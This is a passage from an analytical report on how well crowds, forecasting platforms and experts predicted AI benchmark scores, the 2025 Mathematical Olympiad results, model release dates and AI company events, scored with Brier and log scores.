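It is also possible that forecasters guess wrongly about whether laboratories will attempt a benchmark and publish the score. A record can't rise if nobody reports a better result, so it is reasonable to allow for this. Steinhardt did so explicitly. He counted six leading language-model papers since early 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is:

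e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

He guessed that papers specifically about mathematics would appear at a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none in a given year. He combined the two estimates into a 12% chance of no significant progress on MATH, allowing for the likelihood that both sources would produce nothing in the same year and that a laboratory might not test its model on MATH.

Allowing for the chance that nobody would try to improve the score makes little difference to the forecast. If somebody did try, Steinhardt expected a median of 71%, with a quarter of the probability below 64%. Adding a 12% chance of no progress lowers the median only to about 69%. This could explain an error as large as the one on MATH in 2022 only if a crowd strongly doubted that anyone would try.

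Non-reporting can also make forecasts too high, as on the questions in Dillon's sample where apparently nobody had attempted the task. The clearest case of the opposite mistake is from the survey about 2025, where some respondents expected laboratories not to report high scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI also attributes the error to respondents who didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

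No single cause explains all of these results. Anchoring could explain Hypermind's result on MMLU, and an unexpected jump could explain the result on MATH, while doubts about reporting seem to matter only on particular benchmarks. The difference between Hypermind and Metaculus in 2022 suggests that who is forecasting, and how closely they follow AI, matters at least as much as these causes. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by randomly choosing which forecasters see the current record.

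### Has the bias continued in 2026?

No platform seems to have published a comparable test since Prieto's. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still list a lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The newest evidence comes from expert panels and individuals, and again suggests that their forecasts of AI capabilities were too low.

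Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. The evaluation organisation METR measures this as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

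On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median. The record needed to rise another 13% to pass the superforecasters' median, which would take about two months even if the time horizon doubled only once a year. All three medians were therefore very likely too low. However, this is only one question, and its outcome depended on a single model release, much as the MATH outcome depended on Minerva.

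Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, published ten predictions in January 2026 and scored them in August. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder tasks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead of her predictions, with several AI systems getting perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Organising events was roughly on track, with no sign that an AI could plan a wedding unaided.

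By mid-August, AI had managed or probably managed three of Cotra's five easier tasks, and arguably one of her five harder ones, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. If her forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the expected totals by the end of December would be four easier tasks and one harder one. So the evidence that she was too cautious comes mainly from how early in the year these results arrived. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work. In January, some people whose views she respects had told her that her predictions were too bullish.

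## How well did crowds foresee the reasoning-model results of 2024 and 2025?

In January 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 77% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at that July's International Mathematical Olympiad. By early July, shortly before AI reached that score, their estimate had fallen to 38%. Forecasters on Manifold and Metaculus mostly expected such results within a year or two, so by then they were more wrong about the timing than about whether AI could do it. But many expected a specialised mathematics program to reach gold, rather than the general language models that did.

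### Reasoning models and the Olympiad

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a very large number of problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct solutions. Giving the trained model more time on a problem usually improves its answer. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model that anyone could download, in January 2025.

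The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, who must write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of that year's problems. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both models got 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, and the Olympiad certified its results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that o1 thought for seconds and the company's new model for hours. One of the new model's developers told Scientific American that the extra thinking time gave surprising gains.

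### The price of a gold medal

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems, within the contestants' time limits and without internet access, and the result had to be reported within a month. Archived copies of the market show several of its prices. A date marked "by" in the table is the latest possible date for that price. The scores count the outcome as yes because Google's certified result met these conditions.

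| Date | Traders | Chance of gold | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 September 2024 | 36 | 65% | 0.123 | −0.43 |
| By 31 January 2025 | 52 | 77% | 0.053 | −0.26 |
| April or May 2025 | 142 | 69% | 0.096 | −0.37 |
| Later in April or May 2025 | 206 | 51% | 0.240 | −0.67 |
| About May or June 2025 | 216 | 52% | 0.230 | −0.65 |
| By 1 July 2025 | 294 | 44% | 0.314 | −0.82 |
| By 9 July 2025 | 318 | 38% | 0.384 | −0.97 |

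These forecasts got worse as the event approached, whereas forecasts usually improve. In the last weeks they scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. If the price moved in a straight line between the known dates, its time-weighted Brier score from September to the announcement was roughly 0.14, which is respectable. A score taken on a single day could have made the crowd look excellent or poor, depending on the day.

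The last price before the news is uncertain. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* remembered a Manifold market at about 40%, and another trader remembered about 26%, possibly in a different market. A 26% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.55.

A much larger market fell in a similar way. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* grew out of a public disagreement in 2022 between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI. It would resolve yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and it did after Christiano confirmed the result. Its price fell from 79% in mid-January to 45% by 12 July, when it had about 2,900 traders. This makes it unlikely that a few careless bets caused the smaller market's decline, but the two markets aren't independent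 evidence, because the same people could trade in both.

### Why traders lost confidence

The early optimism came mainly from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. In July 2024, with help from a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, a silver-medal performance. The larger market's history links a 20-point rise to a retracted article that leaked the news and another 30-point rise to the official announcement. It also includes OpenAI's announcement of o1, but lists no price change for it. It links a 7-point rise to a comment in which a trader wondered how o3-mini would do on the 2024 problems.

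In mid-January 2025, traders were less sure that a laboratory would make a valid attempt at the International Mathematical Olympiad than that such an attempt would do well. In one Manifold market, the chance that AI would win at least a bronze medal by the end of 2025 stood at 87%. Gold was at 79%, which left 13% for no medal and 8% for bronze or silver. An AI system had reached silver the year before, so winning no medal would probably have meant that nobody tried or that the attempt broke the time limit. AlphaProof had needed up to three days for some problems in 2024, while human contestants get four and a half hours for three.

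The USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps to select the American team, took place on 19 and 20 March 2025, and a paper soon reported that leading language models scored below 5% on it. Traders commenting on Manifold tried to reconcile this with the models' strong results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. One explanation was that companies had trained their models on problems with short answers, so the models had learned shortcuts that don't work in proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 then scored about 25% on the same contest, but a sceptic pointed out that it was tested two weeks after the problems became public.

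The American results can't explain the whole decline. Traders were already discussing them when the price was 69%, and the larger fall, to 51%, came later. In between, one trader on Manifold said that real-money markets were at about 30%, and another replied that those markets probably required an open-source AI. Polymarket's contract, listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, did depend on two named prizes. The comparison may still have persuaded some people that Manifold's price was too high.

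Further discouraging evidence appeared in June, after the price on Manifold had steadied at 52%. One trader reported that o3 kept giving the same wrong answer to a simple puzzle about circles. Others mentioned a paper on the weaknesses of language models in competitive programming and an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao. One of them thought Tao was implying that AI couldn't solve the problems within the time limit, and suspected that he had inside information. Another guessed that many people proposing problems would test them on a language model first and change them until current models failed, though several traders disagreed.

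Most of this evidence was about publicly available models, while the models that won gold were unreleased. The best public clue about the unreleased models was more favorable. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an enhanced version of Gemini 2.5, had solved one of the harder problems from the American contest. The price was still lower in July than in May, so traders probably gave the announcement too little weight.

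Forecasters can hardly be blamed for missing the rest. According to Brown, the OpenAI result came from a research idea that few people had believed in, and even fewer had thought the result possible. A crowd without access to the model has little chance of predicting a result that surprises the laboratory's own staff.

### Metaculus's date questions

Metaculus asked when an AI would win gold, and both of its questions set stricter conditions than Manifold's. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?* requires an open-source system, and Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* requires a language model that the public can use. Neither of the winning models qualified in July 2025. These are the medians, with the number of forecasters in brackets where it is known:

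| Forecast made | Open-source AI | Publicly available language model |
|---|---|---|
| By 8 October 2024 | July 2026 (281) | |
| By 23 December 2024 | | November 2025 (15) |
| By 4 July 2025 | 21 June 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| August to October 2025 | 15 August 2026 (296) | |
| November 2025 | 28 August 2026 (297) | 24 July 2026 (28) |

The medians for early July 2025 appeared as related forecasts on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023).

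The two platforms' forecasts are compatible, although these dates make Metaculus users look more pessimistic than Manifold's traders. In December 2024, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution for a publicly available model ran from June 2025 to August 2026, so its users put the chance of success by the end of July 2025 between 25% and 50%. Manifold's traders gave 77% a month later, but their question covered any AI, including private and specialised systems, so a gold for a public model was only one of the ways it could happen.

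Both medians moved later after AI had won gold, probably because the winning models were private. OpenAI said that it would not release a model with the same mathematical ability for several months, and the next Olympiad was a year away. The December forecasters had expected this question to resolve too early. Their median was November 2025, but that month the question was still open and the median forecast was eight months away.

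The open-source forecast may also have been partly out of date. In November 2025, a quarter of its probability was still on dates before 15 July 2025, although the question had not resolved. The more likely reason is that many forecasters had not revisited their predictions, though a few may have thought an earlier result would turn out to qualify. The number of forecasters had grown by only 16 in about 13 months. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but this does little to keep a forecast current when few people make new predictions.

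One Metaculus date question about a similar contest, this one in programming, has resolved. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI)?* (qumeric, 2022) had 41 forecasters and resolved to 3 February 2025, six weeks after OpenAI announced o3. The median Community Prediction was 28 November 2025, which was 298 days too late. The median alone isn't enough to calculate a CRPS or log score, and the error could have been a mild or a severe surprise, depending on how wide the distribution was.

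### Scores on the other questions

For binary questions, the last column gives the Brier score.

| Question | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the 2025 Olympiad (Manifold) | By 31 January 2025 | 77% | Yes | 0.053 |
| The same | By 9 July 2025 | 38% | Yes | 0.384 |
| Gold by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | By 19 January 2025 | 79% | Yes | 0.044 |
| The same | By 12 July 2025 | 45% | Yes | 0.303 |
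| At least bronze by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | By 19 January 2025 | 87% | Yes | 0.017 |
| AI matches the best human score at the 2025 Olympiad (Manifold) | By 14 March 2025 | 26% | No | 0.068 |
| Gold at the informatics Olympiad (Metaculus) | Before resolution | 28 November 2025 | 3 February 2025 | 298 days late |
| Gold for a public language model (Metaculus) | By 23 December 2024 | November 2025 | Still open in November 2025 | None yet |

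Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, which asked about matching the best human score, is the only binary question here on which the price was too high. It had only four traders, so the 26% could easily represent one person's opinion. The outcome in the table follows from the scores, since some students solved all six problems. Five of the six binary rows depend on the same event or one it implies, so averaging them would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

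Another market's score depends on what counts as a model. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal performance* stood at 12% by 9 July, with nine traders. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, later claimed to have got all five solutions from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no further training, by running it inside a program that controlled its attempts. The forecast's Brier score is 0.774 if that counts and 0.014 if it doesn't. After the Olympiad, the market's price was 5%, so the 19 people who had traded by then mostly expected it not to count.

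### Was it the jump or the timing?

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 did not foresee the jump in AI's mathematical ability. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, for log scores of −2.53 and −1.83. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, had been a doctoral student of Jacob Steinhardt, who organised the Hypermind forecasts of MATH scores. Wei recalled in July 2025 that Steinhardt had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI progress in mathematics by that month. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

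Christiano later explained his low figure in the comments on Manifold. He first thought a gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. He thought people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for AI. He also said that public progress in mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so he attributed most of his error to fast progress.

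By September 2024, the crowd no longer doubted that an AI could win a gold medal, and its remaining error was mostly about timing. Traders put the chance of a gold within ten months at 65%, and Metaculus's median forecast for a gold by an open-source system, a harder condition, was less than two years away.

Even so, the price doesn't show that some forecasters misjudged what kind of system would win gold. One trader on Manifold wrote in spring 2025 that language models had never been the most likely route, and an earlier commenter there expected that the winner wouldn't be "just an LLM". A few weeks before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for a bronze or silver. Google's official result came from a language model that wrote its proofs in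 ordinary English. Traders who bought yes because of AlphaProof made a profit despite their mistaken reasoning, which a Brier score doesn't measure.

In early July, traders gave any AI a 38% chance of gold, but gave a model published before the contest only 12%. If the two prices are comparable, traders placed about two thirds of the chance of gold on a system that nobody had published yet, and both announced results did come from such systems. This is slight evidence that the crowd understood how far ahead the laboratories' private models were, since the second price comes from only nine traders.

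The arithmetic of a medal also makes the timing hard to forecast. Suppose a model needs five correct proofs for gold, it can solve five of the problems in principle, and it succeeds on each with probability r, independently of the others. Its chance of gold is then:

P(gold) = r⁵

A model that solves half of the manageable problems (r = 0.5) has a 3% chance of gold. The chance rises to 33% at r = 0.8 and 77% at r = 0.95, so a moderate gain in reliability can make gold much more likely. A trader who watched only the public scores in spring 2025 would have seen little sign that gold was close.

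### Did the gold reveal a new capability?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concludes that the models' results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad taught us little, based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. An Olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, Chen rated five problems 25 or lower, which had happened only one other time since 2000. He rated the sixth 50, a level that only two other problems had reached in that time, and neither model solved it.

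AI systems had already solved problems at least as hard as the five. Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved the hardest of the five, given four tries and a procedure for choosing among 32 candidate answers each time. The contest therefore showed only that the new models' ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", and it did not show whether they had caught up with AlphaProof.

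Epoch AI also examined the proofs and found that three of the five followed the same straightforward path as a human solution. The models' reliability impressed the reviewer, because each model could submit only one answer per problem and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. This reliability matters outside mathematics too, because most professional work, like a proof written in ordinary language, is hard for a computer to check.

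This argument's weakness is that Chen's ratings measure difficulty for humans. Chen rated the first problem 5, the easiest of the six, yet no publicly available model solved it in the tests that Epoch AI cites. Human contestants can see in a picture that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same problem, while the language models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. This may have been one of the harder problems for the models, and solving it may have been a new achievement. Epoch AI had warned before the contest that people and AI systems find different problems difficult.

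*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* takes the opposite view, that the method matters more than the medal. If general techniques produced these proofs, similar gains should follow in other kinds of reasoning. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since one is about the problems and the other is about the training. The contest did not show whether such models could solve the hardest Olympiad problems, but several AI systems got perfect scores a year later.

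The unusual set of problems also affects how harshly to judge the crowd. Epoch AI had given only a 5% chance that a language model would either show real creativity or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Both models solved problem 3, so the forecast, taken literally, has a Brier score of 0.90. But the forecast was meant to be about harder problems, and problem 3 had a difficulty rating of only 25 that year.

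The same luck helped the models to gold. Imagine a system that always solves the easy and medium problems and never the hard ones. In most years it would solve four, which was enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025. Five problems were within the range of such a system in about 2 of the 26 contests since 2000. Its chance of gold at a randomly chosen Olympiad is therefore roughly:

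0.08 + 0.92 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35

This estimate is cautious, because the 2025 models may have been able to solve harder problems than the contest gave them. It is close to the July price of 38% partly by coincidence, since traders knew little about the unreleased models and also had to allow for the chance that no laboratory would try. But even someone who knew that the models could reliably solve medium problems, and nothing harder, would have had reason to put the chance of gold well below 50%.

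## How accurate were forecasts of model releases and company events?

In September 2024, traders expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 about six months earlier than it did, but from spring 2025 their forecasts were close to the true date. Forecasts for GPT-6 were six to nine months too late. There seems to be no published overall score for release forecasts, so most of the scores below are calculated from archived prices for a few well-known models. There is even less data for scoring forecasts of events such as firings and funding rounds. Nobody seems to have published how often the favourite wins the monthly markets on which company has the best AI model.

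### From deadlines to dates

Metaculus usually asks for a probability distribution over release dates. Markets more often list a ladder, a set of yes-or-no contracts on the same release with successive deadlines. Other markets cover which company will lead a ranking at the end of the month, with a separate contract for each company.

A ladder implies a date distribution, because a model that comes out before August has also come out before September. The gap between two neighbouring prices is the chance of a release between those deadlines. In an invented example, three contracts stand at 20%, 50% and 80%:

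| Period | Implied chance of release |
|---|---|
| Before the first deadline | 20% |
| Between the first and second | 30% |
| Between the second and third | 30% |
| After the third, or never | 20% |

If the company releases the model between the second and third deadlines, the first two contracts resolve no and the third resolves yes. The mean Brier score is:

(0.20² + 0.50² + (1 − 0.80)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.11

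This is a coarse version of the CRPS, but the result depends on which deadlines the platform lists. Adding a contract with a much later deadline, priced at 99%, would lower the mean to 0.08 without improving the forecast of the date.

The log score avoids that problem by using only the probability of the period in which the release happened, here ln(0.30) = −1.20. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, divide it into two parts:

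ln(0.30) = ln(0.80) + ln(0.30 / 0.80) = −0.22 − 0.98

The first part is the penalty for doubting that the release would happen by the last deadline. The second is the penalty for being unsure of the date, given that it did happen.

Fan and colleagues applied this method to 282 Polymarket ladders on geopolitical conflicts and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, a share small enough that it could be due to chance. For 42 events, they also treated the first deadline priced at 50% or more on the day before the event as the forecast date. The median forecast was 18 days too late.

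If this carries over to AI, it is a bad sign for markets on model releases. Few people doubted that OpenAI would eventually release GPT-5, so nearly all the uncertainty was about the date.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. These are some of Metaculus's forecasts:

| Forecast made | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
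| Apparently 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 18 May 2024 to 10 February 2025 | 347 days early |
| By December 2024 | 5 July 2025 | 1 May to 30 September 2025 | 33 days early |
| Last forecast, announcement | 14 August 2025 | 30 July to 12 September 2025 | 7 days late |
| Last forecast, public availability | 12 August 2025 | 3 August to 3 September 2025 | 5 days late |

The first row is weak evidence. It comes from a conditional question, archived under Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, in which users estimated GPT-5's release date given an assumption about deepfakes in the news in 2023. A similar question with an assumption about legislation had a median of 17 November 2025, 102 days too late. The assumptions probably had little effect on OpenAI's schedule, so the 15-month difference between the two forecasts suggests that few people had forecast carefully.

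Metaculus published scores for the other two questions. The crowd's Baseline score was 7.0 on *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) and 11.6 on *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024). Both are only slightly better than the score for spreading probability evenly over the range of dates, though they are averages that include the long period when the release was far off. The Peer scores, 59.2 and 47.0, are of little use for judging the crowd's accuracy, even though they are much higher.

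The last forecasts were also partly out of date. On the announcement question, a quarter of the probability was on dates up to 30 July, which had already passed when OpenAI released the model. Many users had probably not revised their forecasts, as on the Olympiad questions.

Manifold's traders were further off than Metaculus users in autumn 2024, though the two forecasts were made at different times. In September, Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave probabilities for six deadlines, rising from 2% for a release before October to 62% for one before March 2025. If the probability rose steadily between deadlines, the median date was about 11 February 2025, which was half a year off. The mean Brier score over the six deadlines still looks respectable, at 0.108, because the earliest deadlines were only weeks away and traders had rightly given them low probabilities.

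By April 2025, the ladder in Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* was much closer:

| Deadline | Price | Implied chance for the preceding month | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | 1% | 1% | No | 0.000 |
| 1 June | 10% | 9% | No | 0.010 |
| 1 July | 31% | 21% | No | 0.096 |
| 1 August | 46% | 15% | No | 0.212 |
| 1 September | 70% | 24% | Yes | 0.090 |
| 1 October | 84% | 14% | Yes | 0.026 |
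| 1 November | 90% | 6% | Yes | 0.010 |
| 1 December | 91% | 1% | Yes | 0.008 |
| 1 January 2026 | 91% | 0% | Yes | 0.008 |
| 1 February | 95% | 4% | Yes | 0.003 |

The mean Brier score is 0.046 over all ten deadlines but 0.106 over the four from July to October, when the date was really in question.

The median was about 6 August, one day before the release. Being that close was luck, because the middle half of the distribution ran from late June to mid-September. But the ladder still contained information about timing. August was the most likely month, at 24%. Fan and colleagues compare each ladder with a reference that has the same total probability, here 95%, but gives every remaining day the same chance of a release if none has happened yet. The reference would have given August only 9% or 10%.

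Another Manifold market, *When will GPT 5 be released?*, asked for the exact month. At about the same time, it had May at 29% and August at 10%. Its log score for August is −2.30, compared with −1.43 for the ladder. Both markets were fairly small (only 19 people had traded the ladder's October contract), so neither price is good evidence of what Manifold's users as a whole believed.

Comparing one deadline over time is fairer than comparing ladders with different deadlines:

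| Forecast made | Platform | Deadline | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Manifold | Before March 2025 | 62% | No | 0.384 |
| November 2024 | Manifold | Before March 2025 | 28% | No | 0.078 |
| December 2024 | Manifold | Before March 2025 | 15% | No | 0.023 |
| April 2025 | Manifold | Before September 2025 | 70% | Yes | 0.090 |
| About July 2025 | Manifold | Before September 2025 | 75% | Yes | 0.063 |
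| Early August 2025 | Polymarket | By 10 August 2025 | 75% | Yes | 0.063 |

The November and December prices come from Manifold's *OpenAI* topic page. The April and July prices come from different markets with slightly different rules, but they suggest traders learned little in those three months about whether the model would arrive by the end of August. Traders became more confident that it would not arrive by the end of July. The price for that deadline fell from 46% to 24%, and its Brier score improved from 0.212 to 0.058.

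Forecasters relied on hints from OpenAI for the last step, narrowing GPT-5's expected release from a month to a week. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025) attributes the rise in the odds on Polymarket to a podcast appearance by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, his posts on X and leaks to the press. It also mentions speculation that new accounts making large purchases belonged to insiders. In April 2023, a forecast had fallen after Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023).

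The crowds' final forecasts about GPT-5 were almost perfect, but they reveal little about foresight because they came so late. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023), 176 forecasters on the site INFER gave a final probability of 2.27% that OpenAI would release the model in 2023. That earned a Brier score of 0.0005, but the year was almost over. On Metaculus, 393 people ended at 99.9% for an announcement in 2025, after OpenAI had already made one.

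### Three releases of 2026

GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and GPT-6 all attracted forecasts in 2026. They are included because they were prominent, regardless of how well the crowd did. Only GPT-6 has a forecast made many months ahead.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In late 2025, a forecast shown beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) had a median of 9 March 2027 for GPT-6, with the middle half of the forecast between 26 September 2026 and 15 December 2027. Another copy of the forecast, with 17 forecasters instead of 16, had a median of 27 May 2027. The medians were 187 and 266 days too late, and in both, the crowd gave less than a 25% chance of a release by 3 September 2026.

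Forecasters may have expected another long wait because GPT-5 had taken so long. Another 29-month gap would have put GPT-6 at about the start of 2028, so the crowd did expect OpenAI to move faster than before, but still underestimated its pace. With so few forecasters, the error is weak evidence of how a busy market would have done.

Crowd forecasts were too early for GPT-4, too early for GPT-5 until the spring before its release, and too late for GPT-6. *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) drew 37 forecasters, whose median date was 21 August 2022. OpenAI announced the model nearly seven months later, in March 2023. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, so this miss has no official score.

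For GPT-5.5, the available prices cover only the last days. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reports these Polymarket prices:

| Deadline | About 16 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 64% | 93% |
| 30 April | 89% | 98.9% |

The jump followed a leak through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A week ahead, traders were fairly sure the model would arrive in April but much less sure it would arrive by the 23rd. A 64% forecast for the earlier deadline scores 0.13 if OpenAI met it and 0.41 if OpenAI missed it by even a day. An article about surging odds is a biased source of forecasts, since nobody would have written it if the odds had stayed flat.

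Struct, which shows trading data from Polymarket, listed contracts for a Claude Mythos release by 9, 10, 15 and 30 June 2026, all at 100%. Somebody who counted final prices could record these as four correct forecasts, but they all concern one release, and the prices don't show what traders expected beforehand.

Companies sometimes release a model in stages. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, noted that the model began reaching Business and Pro customers a day after its debut. When contracts have daily deadlines, a one-day gap can decide whether they pay out.

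### Company events

Company events range from those with a date on the calendar, such as a shareholder vote, to complete surprises. The difference matters a great deal for accuracy. Fan and colleagues counted an event as correctly predicted if its busiest contract stood at 50% or higher:

| Time before the event | Scheduled central-bank decisions | Unscheduled geopolitical events |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | 43% |
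| 1 day | 100% | 56% |

Among the unscheduled events, the median price one day ahead was 97% for talks, meetings and calls but 32% for both military strikes and ceasefires. People can often see preparations for a meeting, while the planners of a strike have reason to hide it. Company events may follow the same pattern, though nobody seems to have tested this.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without public warning on 17 November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within five days. A fair score would need a price from a market on his departure that was already open on 16 November. Markets opened after the news could only cover what would happen next, such as whether he would return. This problem is common with surprises. For 76 of the 208 geopolitical events, the busiest contract had opened within the last week.

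Even a low price from before the removal wouldn't prove that the crowd had forecast badly. Suppose traders give each of 33 chief executives a 3% chance of leaving within a year, and one of them leaves. The forecast for the one who leaves scores 0.94 and each of the others scores 0.0009, for an average of 0.03. The traders were almost perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looks only at the departure, because it became famous, sees only the score of 0.94.

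Funding rounds, restructurings and stock listings usually fall between scheduled events and surprises. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, for example, involved months of public discussion with two state attorneys general, so outsiders could see it coming without knowing the day. Struct lists two Polymarket contracts of this kind, with prices from June 2026:

| Event by 31 December 2026 | Price of yes | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
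|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lists its shares | 45% | 0.303 | 0.203 |
| Anthropic's valuation reaches $1.75 trillion | 59% | 0.168 | 0.348 |

Both prices were close to even, so either result is very weak evidence of the traders' skill. Even with exactly the right probabilities, they should expect a score of about 0.25 on the first contract and 0.24 on the second.

In early August 2025, Polymarket gave a 74% chance that OpenAI would release a web browser that year. OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.068.

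Announcements are unusual because the company can make the event happen by choosing its words. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing in the following year that it had developed AGI. When GPT-6 came out, OpenAI welcomed its audience to "the AGI era", and Fried reports that executives said the model could mark the arrival of AGI. The forecasts score between 0.72 and 0.79 if that counts as the announcement, and about 0.02 or better if it doesn't.

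The broadest evidence on company events remains the score for Manifold's OpenAI markets, which did somewhat better than its AI markets in general. But that score combines company news with model releases, so it doesn't show whether traders were better at forecasting one than the other.

### Which company has the best model?

Polymarket's monthly "best AI model" markets use a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The company whose model has the highest score at noon in New York on the last day of the month wins. If two companies tie, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

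These markets attract a lot of money, but much of it is traded on companies with little chance of winning. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, the November 2025 market had $7.5 million in trading. Google won, but its contract accounted for only $833,000 of that, while the contract on the French company Mistral drew $2.7 million. Traders were probably collecting small, nearly certain profits by betting against Mistral. Total volume is therefore a poor guide to how much thought went into the favourite's price.

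These are some favourites' prices at different horizons:

| Price date | Ranking date | Favourite | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Google | 83% |
| About January 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Google | 79% |
| Mid-May 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | 70% |
| First half of June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | 87% |

If such prices are well calibrated, the favourite should win about 80% of the time at horizons of a few weeks to a few months. That figure reflects traders' expectations, not measured results. Even a full year of monthly markets would measure the success rate poorly, because with a true rate of 80%, the favourite could easily win anywhere from 7 to 12 times out of 12.

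The lead can also change quickly. In about January 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) had Anthropic at 3.6%. By mid-May, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* had it at 69.6%. A month before the ranking date, a rival still has time to release a better model. A week before, that is less likely, and a day before, traders can look at the leaderboard. The favourite should then win nearly every time, so the one-day success rate would measure little forecasting ability. A more informative measure would be how often traders correctly expected the current leader to lose its place. Mousterou (2025) suspected that the January 2025 prices mostly followed past rankings.

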